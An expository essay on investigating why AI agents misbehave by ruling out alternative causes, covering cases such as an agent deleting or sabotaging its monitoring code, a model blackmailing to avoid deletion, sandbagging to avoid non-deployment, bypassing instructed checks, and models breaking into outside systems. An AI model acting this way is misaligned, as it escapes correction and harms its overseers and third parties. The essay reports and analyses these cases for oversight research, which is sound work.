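# Inferring hidden causes of AI behaviour by ruling out alternatives

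## What does it mean to infer a hidden cause by ruling out the others?

When an AI system does something nobody asked for, its developer can usually see what it did but not why. Investigators then list the possible causes and try to rule them out until one remains, roughly as a doctor does with a puzzling symptom. Researchers who do this have begun to call it model forensics. The reasoning is much older than AI systems, and philosophers still disagree about when to trust it.

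The usual example is a hypothetical coding agent that damages the code that monitors it. In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, the agent deletes the monitoring code. In Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that*, it plants a bug there, and in Gerson and Aditya's *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, it introduces a security hole. In each version the act looks damning, but the agent's reason for it is unclear.

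Such an agent is a language model with access to tools. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this to produce sentences, programs, or commands that a computer carries out. Training sets the billions of numbers inside the function. No programmer wrote them, so no line of source code explains why the model took an action. Investigators can instead read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before an answer or action. They can also examine the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all the activations, but they come without labels.

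Why might the agent have deleted the code? At least five answers are plausible:

- It was confused about what the code did.
- Its instructions were ambiguous, and it took them to call for the deletion. Gerson and Aditya found something like this in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that kept failing easy arithmetic after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. It looked like self-preservation. The chain of thought suggested that R1 had read the document as an instruction to do badly, and when they reworded the material the low scores fell from about 60% of runs to between 4% and 7%.
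- It believed that it was in a test or a game. Google's Gemini models have sometimes treated an evaluation as a puzzle with an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences.
- It was trying to help, for instance by removing code that slowed the program down.
- It meant to escape oversight.

Each of these is a candidate cause, a proposed explanation of why the system behaved as it did that is precise enough to test. Most of the five still need to be stated more precisely. All the candidates that an investigation considers make up its hypothesis set.

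The innocent explanations are plausible. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out, on closer inspection, to have a benign explanation. The cases were chosen to make this point, so they don't show how often this happens, and some of the explanations are only arguably benign. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risk, which many people would still find worrying.

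What the company should do next depends on which explanation is true. A simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough to stop a confused agent. An agent that intends to subvert oversight may work around the filter, so the company would need sturdier and more expensive defences. Mistaking confusion for subversion wastes money and goodwill, while the opposite mistake leaves a hostile agent restrained only by a filter it can get past. Gerson and Aditya expect the second mistake to be more common, since people tend to under-react while the ambiguity lasts.

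### Misalignment and mistake

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, supply the usual names for the two diagnoses. They call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that doesn't know a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a power cut.

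Whether a system counts as misaligned depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues interpret broadly. They count as misaligned a system with an "instinctive" bias learned in training, and also one that training has led to sincerely believe that the developer is wrong and some harmful action is good. The Alignment Forum post adopts their terms but defines misalignment more narrowly, requiring that the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway. An agent that deletes monitoring code out of a trained reflex could therefore be misaligned under Shah and colleagues' definition but mistaken under the post's, even with no disagreement about the facts.

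The two words do not cover every case either. Shah and colleagues say their areas of risk are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Another of those areas is misuse, in which a user instructs the system to do harm. Suppose a disgruntled employee told the agent to break the monitor. Proof that the agent understood what it was doing would rule out a mistake, but the harm would still trace back to the employee.

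A case from 2026 illustrates the range of possible causes between confusion and sabotage. In July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models kept writing in their chains of thought that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures based on those statements.

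Anthropic later withdrew that account. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's investigators reran the model from points in the record of that incident, after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to think they came from a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and reports no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic is assessing its own product, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate separately. But if Anthropic is right, an investigator who considered only confusion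 and an attempt to escape oversight would have reached the wrong answer whichever one they ruled out.

### Three kinds of hidden cause

People who ask why a model did something may want different kinds of answer. One kind is a feature of the input, such as a sentence in the instructions or a file the agent opened. Another is a mechanism or representation in the network. In *Position*, a paper on the standard of evidence for claims of human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) give work on refusal as a good example. Researchers found a pattern in the activations that seemed to carry a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. When they removed it (ablation), the refusals disappeared while general ability stayed close to normal. A third kind of answer is a motive or disposition, such as laziness or a wish to avoid shutdown. Gupta and colleagues also count the training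 signal as a possible cause, an earlier one that would explain how a mechanism or disposition arose.

These answers are easy to confuse, but they are compatible. A sentence in the prompt can trigger a mechanism that embodies a disposition, and then all three accounts are true of the same event. Finding a trigger therefore does not rule out a motive.

Finding one cause of a behaviour can tempt researchers to rule out others too soon, as in experiments on blackmail. Claude Opus 4.1 often blackmailed a person in test scenarios where it faced deletion. Its prompt included an instruction to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%. This was a counterfactual edit, a change to the prompt or environment made to see whether the behaviour changes. It showed that the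 instruction mattered a great deal, but it did not rule out a motive of self-preservation. Such a motive may affect behaviour only when something triggers it, and the model still resorted to blackmail 18% of the time.

Aditya and Gerson draw a useful distinction between motivating and enabling factors. In one of their scenarios, Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, has to polish a funding email and discovers that the firm's main client uses its product to surveil a population. Sometimes the model discloses this to the investors. Moral concern would be a motivating factor. The fact that nobody will check the email is an enabling factor, because it gives the model no reason to disclose but can lead it to act on a reason it already has. Removing an enabling factor may well reduce the behaviour without changing the motive.

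Researchers cannot identify a cause from behaviour alone, because many different causes can produce the same act. Gupta and colleagues name four possible causes of a single behaviour: instruction-following under ambiguity, role-play, a rule of thumb rewarded in training, such as "finish the task", and a genuine internal goal. They hold that a purely behavioural study supports only a statement of the form "in this setting, by this way of scoring, the behaviour occurs at this rate". To say why it occurs, researchers have to intervene and test the alternatives.

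*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a small exercise that illustrates the difficulty. A model has to pay back a friend. In one record, the model has a covert instruction to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. For the other record, the experimenters had a model honestly pay the friend, then changed the friend's address to the misspelt one throughout the record. Both records contain a payment to the wrong address. The challenge is to write a report that incriminates the first model and clears the second.

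Nobody knows the true cause of a real incident, unlike that of an invented pair like this one. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post, says there is no ground truth about why a model takes an action, so it has to rely on agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. The chain of thought is useful mostly for suggesting candidate causes, but it is poor proof of them, as the simulation talk in Anthropic's incidents showed.

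### Do models have motives at all?

The meaning of "motive" may not be clear when applied to a language model. The post reports a doubt, which it credits largely to the researcher Jack Lindsey, that language models have coherent, human-like motivations. A model might hold a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another. One circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components that produces a given behaviour, might drive an action while a different circuit represents disapproval of it. It is also unclear whose motive an investigator would be finding. Developers train a model to play a helpful assistant, but the underlying network may shape what it writes in ways that aren't part of that character. Gupta and colleagues have a related worry that intention is hard to define formally because it is so entangled with goals, beliefs and what the system would have done in other circumstances.

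The post responds by using "motivation" in a weaker sense. Its view is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which people treat a thing as if it had beliefs and desires when that helps them predict it. A motivation is then a simple, easily described factor that helps to explain the model's behaviour across a variety of contexts, and identifying one doesn't require finding a desire inside the network.

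Defined this way, a motive can be tested. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the Kimi series, was given a small coding task that was blocked by existing errors in the program. In 13% of runs, it got around the block without fixing all the errors, against its instructions. If the cause was something like laziness, the model should take this shortcut less often when there are fewer errors, and it did. "Laziness" here is shorthand for a pattern that includes this result. It doesn't imply anything about what the model feels or whether a single component is responsible.

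Under the modest definition, a motive is a factor that explains behaviour across contexts, so an investigator cannot identify one from a single incident, such as the deletion of monitoring code. The investigator has to find out how the same agent behaves elsewhere. The definition also doesn't clarify the word "knowingly", which is still needed to distinguish misalignment from a mistake.

### Two ways to argue from a list

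Once the investigators have their list of candidate causes and some evidence, they can reason in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both end with one candidate left.

The disjunctive syllogism has the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". For example, a parcel is either with the neighbour or at the depot, and the neighbour does not have it, so it is at the depot. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Applied to the agent, the argument is that it was either confused or subverting oversight, and it was not confused, so it was subverting oversight.

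Abduction, also called inference to the best explanation, means inferring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, uses the example of smoking. By the early twentieth century, considerable data suggested that lung cancer was more frequent among smokers. Smoking might cause the cancer, or the correlation might be a coincidence. The statistician R. A. Fisher seriously proposed a third explanation, that the cancer might cause the smoking because an unconscious irritation from the disease could lead people to smoke. Most scientists concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, which Dellsén argues explains the data much better than the other two explanations do.

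The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, who seems to have coined the term "abduction", held that a surprising fact gives us reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true if the hypothesis would make that fact unsurprising. Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, defended a stronger version, in which we can accept a theory if it explains the data better than any competitor we have considered.

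The syllogism requires every rival explanation to be false, regardless of how well the remaining one explains the evidence. Abduction requires only that the rivals be worse explanations. In the case of smoking, nobody had to prove that coincidence was impossible, only that it was the worse explanation, so the conclusion could still have been false. Investigations of AI systems tend to mix the two kinds of inference. A team says that it has "ruled out" confusion when it has found that confusion explains the evidence badly, which supports a weaker conclusion than the syllogism would.

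Both forms depend on which hypotheses are on the list. A hypothesis set is exhaustive if it is certain to contain the true cause, and sets for a model's behaviour hardly ever are. The parcel, for example, may have been stolen. An investigator can add a catch-all, the hypothesis that the true cause is not on the list, but "something else" makes no predictions, so it is very hard to test. The worst gaps come from unconceived alternatives, explanations that fit the evidence but that nobody has yet thought of. Anthropic encountered one when it examined Claude Opus 4.5. Testers had slipped fake defamatory material about the company into the model's web search results, and the model made up different results, which looked like deception. A closer look suggested that the model took the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, and that it had been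 trained to ignore such attacks. With only "honest error" and "deception" on the list, an investigator who ruled out error would have concluded that the model was being deceptive, and one who asked which of the two explained the evidence better could easily have done the same. Gerson and Aditya think that the range of plausible explanations will probably widen as models become more capable.

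## When does ruling out the rivals establish the candidate that is left?

Ruling out the rivals proves the last candidate only if the list was complete and every exclusion was correct. Investigators of AI systems can rarely be certain of either, so they have to estimate how probable the last candidate is, which depends heavily on how much probability they leave for causes nobody listed.

### Where a valid argument can go wrong

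The disjunctive syllogism infers B from "A or B" and "not A". There are four possible cases: A and B are both true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is true. "A or B" rules out the case where neither is true, and "not A" rules out the two cases where A is true. The inference is valid because B is true in the one case that remains.

If the argument leads to a false conclusion, at least one premise was false. Suppose investigators wrongly conclude that the coding agent was subverting oversight. Then either the agent was confused and they ruled that out by mistake, or the true cause was never on their list. The same is true of a longer list, but more exclusions can go wrong.

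Philosophers call this eliminative reasoning or eliminative induction. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, divides it into listing the possible explanations and then using evidence to exclude them. McCoy regards the problems with excluding explanations as familiar and soluble, but argues that no defender of the method has properly justified the list. We have a fairly clear idea of what evidence would count against confusion as an explanation, but a much less clear idea of what evidence would show that confusion and four other explanations were the only possibilities.

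Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, is more optimistic. All inductive reasoning involves some risk, and Norton thinks elimination has the advantage of putting that risk in a stated premise, which people can examine. His main example comes from early quantum physics. In 1900 Max Planck derived a formula for the heat radiation of a perfectly black body by assuming that energy came only in separate steps. The formula matched the measurements, but this did not show that the assumption was true, since some less radical theory might have matched them too. In 1911 and 1912 Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré ruled this out. They assumed little more than that the radiation consists of very many parts exchanging energy in equilibrium and that its total energy is finite, and showed that any such theory must include a discontinuity.

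Their argument excluded a whole class of theories at once, including ones nobody had written down. It could do so because physicists had good independent reasons for the general assumption. It is hard to think of a comparable principle that every explanation of a language model's behaviour would have to satisfy.

Norton advises starting from a very large set of possibilities, so that the premise listing them assumes little. McCoy replies that if size were all that mattered, one could list every logically possible explanation. The evidence would then rule out only the explanations that contradict it, leaving an enormous number. The list has to be large enough to contain the truth and small enough for the evidence to select something from it, and McCoy finds no principled way in Norton's work to tell when it is the right size.

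The philosopher John Earman drew a different lesson from the history of gravitational theory, which McCoy recounts. Einstein reached general relativity partly by eliminating alternatives, and the theory then dominated for decades, largely because few people were looking for others. When physicists searched seriously, they found a "zoo" of them. Earman concluded that the earlier physicists had not been justified in giving Einstein's theory a high probability. He proposed making the search part of the method, so that physicists would explore the possible theories, group them by general properties, and design experiments that rule out a whole group at once. McCoy objects that each way of grouping theories relies on assumptions that also need to be justified.

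Even so, sorting explanations is useful for a case like the coding agent's. Either the agent represented the code as a monitor when deleting it, or it did not. These options are exhaustive by logic alone, provided that investigators can say what "represented" means. Strong evidence that it did would exclude every explanation on which it did not, including unlisted ones. But many different explanations would remain, including that the agent meant to escape oversight, that it thought it was in a game, and that it removed the monitor because the monitor slowed the program down.

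### Several causes at once

In logic, "A or B" normally means that at least one is true, and both may be. Norton uses "or" in the exclusive sense, in which only one can be true. This suits his example of the possible colours of ravens, since if all ravens are black, they are not all white. Causes are seldom mutually exclusive. An agent can misread an ambiguous instruction and also be too eager to finish the task, and both can contribute to the same deletion.

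Ruling out A does not show that B acted alone. An exhaustive list contains at least one true cause, but it may not contain all of them, so B may have acted together with a cause that nobody listed. To conclude that B was the only cause, investigators need the stronger premise that the list includes every contributing cause.

Overlapping causes also produce false exclusions. Suppose that A and B are two sentences in the agent's prompt, and that either of them is enough to make it delete the monitor:

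| Sentence A | Sentence B | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | happens |
| present | absent | happens |
| absent | present | happens |
| absent | absent | does not happen |

Both sentences were present in the original incident. The investigators remove A, the agent still deletes the monitor, and they rule out A. They put A back and remove B, the agent deletes the monitor again, and they rule out B as well. If the list has a third candidate, C, they now conclude by elimination that C was the cause, although it had nothing to do with the deletion. Their observations were accurate, but they wrongly assumed that removing a cause by itself must change the outcome.

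A developer who decides that A is harmless and deletes only B will still have an agent that removes its monitor. This is true even though philosophers disagree about whether to call A a cause of the incident when B would have produced it anyway.

The table also shows that testing A while B is absent, or removing both together, would catch the mistake. This soon requires many tests, because each further candidate doubles the number of combinations, and five candidates already give 32. The same mistake is possible inside a network, where two components may each be able to produce a behaviour. If a behaviour needs A and B together, removing either one stops it, so an investigator who removes A and sees the behaviour stop has learned that A was necessary but cannot yet rule out B.

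### How probable is the survivor?

Evidence about language models mostly consists of rates, such as how often a model deletes a file in a hundred runs. A rate usually makes some candidate causes less probable than others without contradicting any of them outright. Forber (2011), in *Reconceiving Eliminative Inference*, grants that statistical evidence causes trouble for strict elimination, but uses strict elimination earlier, to frame the problem that the statistics then address. For instance, if a log shows that the agent never opened a certain file, researchers can rule out that file's contents as a trigger before they count any runs.

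For the candidates that remain there is a simple bound. Suppose that, given all the evidence, the catch-all has a probability of at most e. Suppose also that each rival the investigators have "excluded" keeps some small probability, at most d₁ for one rival, d₂ for another, and so on. If the survivor is false, then either one of the rivals is true or the catch-all is. The probability that at least one of several things is true is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So the probability that the survivor is false is at most e + d₁ + d₂ and so on, which gives

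P(survivor) ≥ 1 − e − Σdᵢ

where Σdᵢ is the sum of the d's for all the rivals.

If investigators get each of the coding agent's four more or less innocent explanations down to 5% and put the catch-all at 10%, the alternatives add up to 30%. The bound then guarantees only 70% for the hypothesis that the agent meant to escape oversight. Saying that a team has ruled out every innocent explanation with 95% confidence makes the result sound considerably stronger than this.

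The bound holds whether or not the candidates exclude one another. If the figures are exact rather than upper limits, the remaining candidate has a probability of exactly 70% when the candidates are mutually exclusive, and at most 90% when it can be true alongside its rivals. The limit is 90% because the catch-all is by definition the case where nothing on the list is true.

The guarantee therefore never exceeds 1 − e, however good the experiments are. Listing more rivals may lower e, but each new rival adds its own d. With ten rivals at 5% each and a catch-all at 10%, the guarantee is only 40%.

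Where do the d's come from? The standard answer is Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A hypothesis has a prior probability before the evidence and a posterior probability after it. The probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true is called the likelihood. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats as basic, the theorem compares two hypotheses that cannot both be true:

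ratio of posteriors = ratio of likelihoods × ratio of priors

Suppose investigators initially consider confusion ten times as plausible as subversion, and treat the two as incompatible. To bring the probability of confusion below 5%, they need evidence that is at least about 200 times as probable under subversion as under confusion (10 divided by 0.05). A single experiment on a model is unlikely to provide evidence that strong, but several independent experiments together might.

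This calculation uses only the two hypotheses in question, so it doesn't depend on what is missing from the list. The probability of confusion can never be larger than its ratio to the probability of subversion. Investigators can therefore put an upper limit on the probability of each listed rival without knowing whether the list is complete, but they can't limit e in this way.

They also can't use a p-value as one of the d's. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some hypothesis is true. The bound needs the probability that the hypothesis is true given the result, which can be very different. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) has an example that shows the difference, although the paper uses it for another purpose. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella, and all five are positive.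 In a careless kitchen each dish has a 20% chance of infection, so the probability of five positives is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. That is the p-value for the hypothesis that the kitchen is careless, and anyone who mistook it for the probability of the hypothesis would reject the hypothesis. But a careful kitchen infects only 1% of its dishes, so there the probability of five positives is 1 in 10 billion. If the inspector considers only these two hypotheses and starts out undecided, she should end up more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

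### What exclusion does to the catch-all

The inspector's near-certainty is still a mistake, as she sees when she realises that the test strips may be contaminated. Contaminated strips would make every dish test positive. If she considers this explanation as plausible before testing as each of the other two, it is now over 3,000 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The evidence is the same, but carelessness had looked nearly certain only because she was comparing it with an explanation that fit the results much worse.

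A catch-all on the list would have kept her from certainty, and some invented numbers for the coding agent show how much difference it makes. The candidates must exclude one another for these calculations, so "subversion" here means subversion without any of the listed innocent causes. Suppose subversion starts with a probability of 0.10, the four innocent rivals with 0.75 together, and the catch-all with 0.15. Investigators then rule out all four rivals, using evidence that is equally likely under subversion and the catch-all. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.25, and dividing each by that total gives 0.40 for subversion and 0.60 for the catch-all.

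The investigators have ruled out every named rival to subversion, but the most probable conclusion is that the cause is something they have not thought of. Ruling out hypotheses raises the probabilities of those that remain in proportion to what they were before. The catch-all, which covers causes nobody has thought of, was one and a half times as probable as subversion at the start, and that ratio has not changed. If the investigators had left the catch-all out, the same evidence would have raised the probability of subversion to 1.

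A successful prediction can support a candidate without ruling out any of its rivals. Suppose investigators put a second monitor in a part of the program that the agent's task gives it no reason to touch. They estimate the probability that the agent will disable it as 0.8 if the agent is trying to subvert oversight, 0.05 under the innocent rivals, and 0.1 under the catch-all for causes outside the list. The agent disables it. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.08 for subversion, 0.0375 for the rivals and 0.015 for the catch-all. These total 0.1325, so the probability of subversion is now about 0.60.

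| | Prior | After excluding the rivals outright | After the successful prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Four innocent rivals | 0.75 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Catch-all | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The successful prediction leaves the innocent rivals with more than a quarter of the probability, but it still raises the probability of subversion more than excluding those rivals would. This is because it also lowers the probability of the catch-all, since some other cause would rarely have led the agent to disable the second monitor. If investigators exclude the rivals and the prediction also succeeds, the probability of subversion rises to about 0.84.

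James Hawthorne argued in 1993 that this still counts as elimination. In his view, as McCoy reports it, refuting the false competitors of a true hypothesis is the essence of Bayesian reasoning. Evidence can count against a competitor without contradicting it, if the competitor made the evidence improbable. In *Eliminative Induction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Vineberg (1996) accepts that whenever one hypothesis becomes more probable, some alternative must become less so. But the alternative may simply be that the hypothesis is false, and she holds that evidence can confirm a theory without counting against a rival that someone has formulated. The example supports her on this point. If subversion and the catch-all had been the only two entries, the second monitor would have been just as informative, even with no named rival to eliminate.

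This calculation depends on the catch-all's 0.1, which was a guess. If unlisted causes would lead the agent to disable the second monitor as often as subversion would, the result is no evidence for one over the other, and the posterior for subversion is 0.34 rather than 0.60. As the catch-all's figure rises from 0 to 1, that posterior falls from 0.68 to 0.30. Investigators should therefore look for predictions that very few other causes could plausibly satisfy. They will also have to defend that judgement, because they cannot calculate it.

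### Why the catch-all has no clear likelihood

A specific hypothesis, such as that a kitchen infects one dish in five, gives each possible result a definite probability. The catch-all's likelihood is an average over all the unlisted explanations, weighted by how plausible each is. Calculating it would require knowing those explanations, and then they could be listed. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the question of what this likelihood is "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future history of science.

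The prior probability that the true cause is unlisted is hardly easier to set. *The “catch-all” factor* (Error Statistics, 2017) reproduces a decades-old exchange between statisticians on this problem. Dennis Lindley gave the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε, the usual mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity, and reasoned within the remaining 1 − ε. George Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance". He also warned that when the alternatives are unspecified, probabilities from different experiments are not comparable. The same applies to AI investigations. If two teams each report 95% for their favoured cause, but one considered three rivals and the other twelve, their figures don't mean the same thing.

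A passage in *The “catch-all” factor* (Error Statistics, 2015) offers a more relaxed view, that adding "something else" to the list works if one can in good faith call it rather improbable. That may be reasonable for a well-understood machine. It is harder to justify for a language model, because several of the alarming cases examined so far had causes that were not among the obvious ones.

Bayesian philosophers have proposed ways to avoid assigning a probability to the catch-all hypothesis. In 1970 Abner Shimony suggested that scientists keep it on the list as a mark of open-mindedness, but without a numerical prior. Salmon preferred to compare only the hypotheses that people have conceived. Rowbottom objects that doing better than the known rivals has no obvious connection with being close to the truth, and philosophers still disagree about how much this matters.

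Earman considered a method in which a new hypothesis is "shaved off" the catch-all, taking some of its probability and leaving the probabilities of the older hypotheses unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which had been part of "something else" and becomes an explicit candidate for explaining a patient's symptoms. Earman objected that each new hypothesis draws on a smaller remainder, so later ones start at a growing disadvantage. If the coding agent's catch-all begins at 0.15 and each new idea takes half of what is left, the third idea starts below 0.02, however good it is. He also thought that shaving off describes scientific revolutions badly, because they bring in radically new theories.

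Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem of the shrinking remainder by never giving the catch-all a numerical probability. In what they call the vocal version of their method, the catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in the equations as symbols without values. The silent version leaves the catch-all out and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the listed hypotheses. In either version, an investigator can still calculate how much more probable one listed hypothesis is than another, because the unknown quantities cancel. They recommend using the silent version in ordinary work and switching to the vocal version when a new hypothesis turns up. The investigator then gives the new hypothesis a prior after the fact, rescales the others and reapplies the old evidence, as the inspector did with her strips. They accept the limitation that the method can guide belief only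 on the temporary supposition that the list contains the truth.

Assuming that the list of candidates is complete affects high and low probabilities differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, dropping that assumption never makes a listed hypothesis more probable. If a team finds that confusion has a probability of 3% given its list, the overall probability of confusion is at most 3%. If it finds that subversion has a probability of 95% given the same list, the overall probability is at most 95% and may be far lower. To get the overall figure, the team multiplies by the probability, given all the evidence, that the list contains the truth. If the catch-all, the possibility that the truth is not on the list, has a probability of 10%, the 95% becomes about 86%. If the catch-all is at 40%, it becomes 57%.

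## Is the best explanation on the list credible if the true one may be missing?

If investigators could show that the true explanation is unlikely to be missing from their list, they could often believe the best explanation on it. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether scientists can ever show this. Some think the history of science gives good reason to expect missing explanations, while others think scientists can sometimes establish that their list is complete.

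### The bad lot objection

Bas van Fraassen raised the best-known objection to inference to the best explanation in his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* gives the usual version of the rule, in which we conclude that hypothesis H is true because it would explain the evidence better than any available competitor.

Van Fraassen's objection can be laid out in four steps:

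1. The rule compares H only with hypotheses that somebody has already thought of.
2. One of these can be better than the others even if all of them are false.
3. To believe H, we need a reason to think that it is more likely true than not, and so a reason to think that the truth is probably on the list.
4. Neither premise of the rule gives us such a reason.

We can therefore accept both premises and still have no good reason to believe H, because the available hypotheses may be a bad lot. Dellsén adapts an example from van Fraassen. A man hears scratching and the patter of little feet in his wall, and his cheese disappears. It does not occur to him that he has a mouse. He considers only an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and a cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these three explanations, but it is still very unlikely.

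Van Fraassen grants that scientists can weigh the evidence for their theories against one another, but denies that the best-supported theory must be probable. So far, he has shown only that they may be choosing from a "bad lot", a list that lacks the true theory. Scientists might reply that they usually do think of the true one.

### The argument from history

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem raised a similar worry, asking whether refuting one of two hypotheses in physics can ever prove the other. *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* (Konstantinou, 2022) quotes him: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Duhem was discussing light. In 1850 Léon Foucault had shown that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which contradicted Newton's theory that light consists of particles. Many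 physicists took this as proof that light is a wave, but quantum physics later replaced both theories with a third.

Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus 2009) sets out the argument in three steps. When past scientists favoured a theory, they typically failed to think of alternatives that later scientists took seriously. Present scientists are therefore probably failing in the same way. So, to the extent that our best theories rest on eliminating the alternatives, we should not believe them.

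Stanford's argument differs from the older pessimistic induction, which holds that most successful past theories turned out to be false and that ours probably will too. A scientific realist, who thinks our best theories are at least roughly true, can answer that today's theories are better than the old ones. Stanford grants this, but his argument is about theorists, and he sees no sign that they have become better at thinking of every serious possibility.

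Stanford considers elimination reliable when we can be reasonably certain that we have considered "all of the most likely, plausible, or reasonable alternatives". Magnus gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor, where one of five suspects must be guilty and the evidence clears four. Stanford challenges its use for theories about remote matters, such as the constitution of matter or the distant history of the Earth. This is still a broad category, and Konstantinou's list of vulnerable conclusions includes the claim that spiders and human beings share a common ancestor.

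Two objections concern Stanford's inference from past scientists to present ones. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith have pointed out that the scientific community can conceive of an alternative even when individual scientists fail to. Konstantinou adds that communication, specialisation and peer review may have made the community more reliable. These changes probably help with alternatives that somebody has thought of, but it is less clear that they help with an idea that has occurred to nobody.

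Another objection, from Magnus, is that even if unconceived alternatives exist, our present evidence may favour the theory we have. To undermine belief in that theory, Stanford needs alternatives that the evidence supports equally well. In 1785, for example, every observation physicists had made was compatible with special relativity, because the objects they observed moved far too slowly for its effects to show. But physicists would have had no reason to take the theory seriously if somebody had proposed it then.

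Stanford would reply that special relativity must have been a serious possibility all along, since scientists eventually accepted it. Magnus thinks this argument would count too many ideas as serious possibilities. If we woke up outside a computer simulation, we would accept that we had been living in one, but that doesn't make the simulation a serious possibility today. If we had to take seriously everything that future evidence might support, we would doubt nearly everything, which Stanford does not want.

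Magnus therefore rejects the sweeping argument that hardly any fundamental theory deserves belief, but accepts a narrower version. For each theory, we have to ask whether the case for it rests on ruling out alternatives and, if so, whether scientists had good reason to think their list of alternatives was complete.

### Is the objection a mistake?

Jonah Schupbach thinks that van Fraassen faults inference to the best explanation for failing to do something no rule of inference can do. Modus ponens ("if A then B; A; therefore B") can also lead people to false conclusions when they start from false premises, and nobody counts this against it. For Schupbach, a good form of inference only has to preserve the quality of what people put into it.

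Dellsén replies that modus ponens can go wrong only if a premise is false. In the mouse example, both premises are true, because the man heard scratching and the prank is the best of his three explanations. One premise mentions the three hypotheses, but they are not premises themselves, so all three can be false while that premise is true.

Schupbach could say that good material includes a list that contains the true explanation. Dellsén tests this standard on another pattern of inference, which concludes that a source's latest hypothesis is true because evidence has refuted all its earlier ones. This is excellent reasoning if we may assume that the source was right at least once. Without that assumption, it means trusting a source whose every tested hypothesis has failed.

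Schupbach also suggests that people who infer the best explanation already assume that the truth is on their list. This seems plausible, and adding the assumption as a premise repairs the inference. But van Fraassen asked for a reason to believe that premise, and we still need one.

Peter Lipton, the most influential defender of inference to the best explanation, argued that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless their background theories were roughly true. Those background theories came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking. So, he concluded, if we grant that scientists rank theories reliably, as van Fraassen does, we must also grant that they tend to think of true ones.

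Dellsén distinguishes two meanings of "reliable" in this argument. Scientists may well be reliable at ranking theories by how well the evidence supports them, but evidence can mislead, so their background theories could still be false. They often aren't reliable at ranking theories by how close they are to the truth. When Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, for example, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents, partly because it indicated that continents could not move as fast as his theory required. Geologists therefore ranked the theories correctly on their evidence but put the wrong one first, and the evidence came to favour drift only in the 1950s or 1960s.

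Lipton also proposed comparing a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. Suppose you come home to a broken lock and missing valuables. A break-in would explain what you found, while "there was no break-in" explains nothing, so the comparison isn't between two explanations. Almost any explanation, however silly, would beat its negation in the same way.

### Changing the rule

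Dellsén concludes that defenders should revise the rule. Many have followed Alan Musgrave in requiring the best explanation to be good enough as well as better than its rivals. This requirement would stop the man from inferring a prank, but nobody has worked out how good an explanation must be to meet it.

Dellsén, drawing on Peirce, prefers to weaken the conclusion: the best available explanation should be adopted as a working hypothesis and investigated further. It then matters much less if the true explanation is missing from the list, because an investigator has nothing better to start with than the best idea available. Dellsén requires a longer and more demanding process for high confidence that a theory is true, and that process may not produce such confidence.

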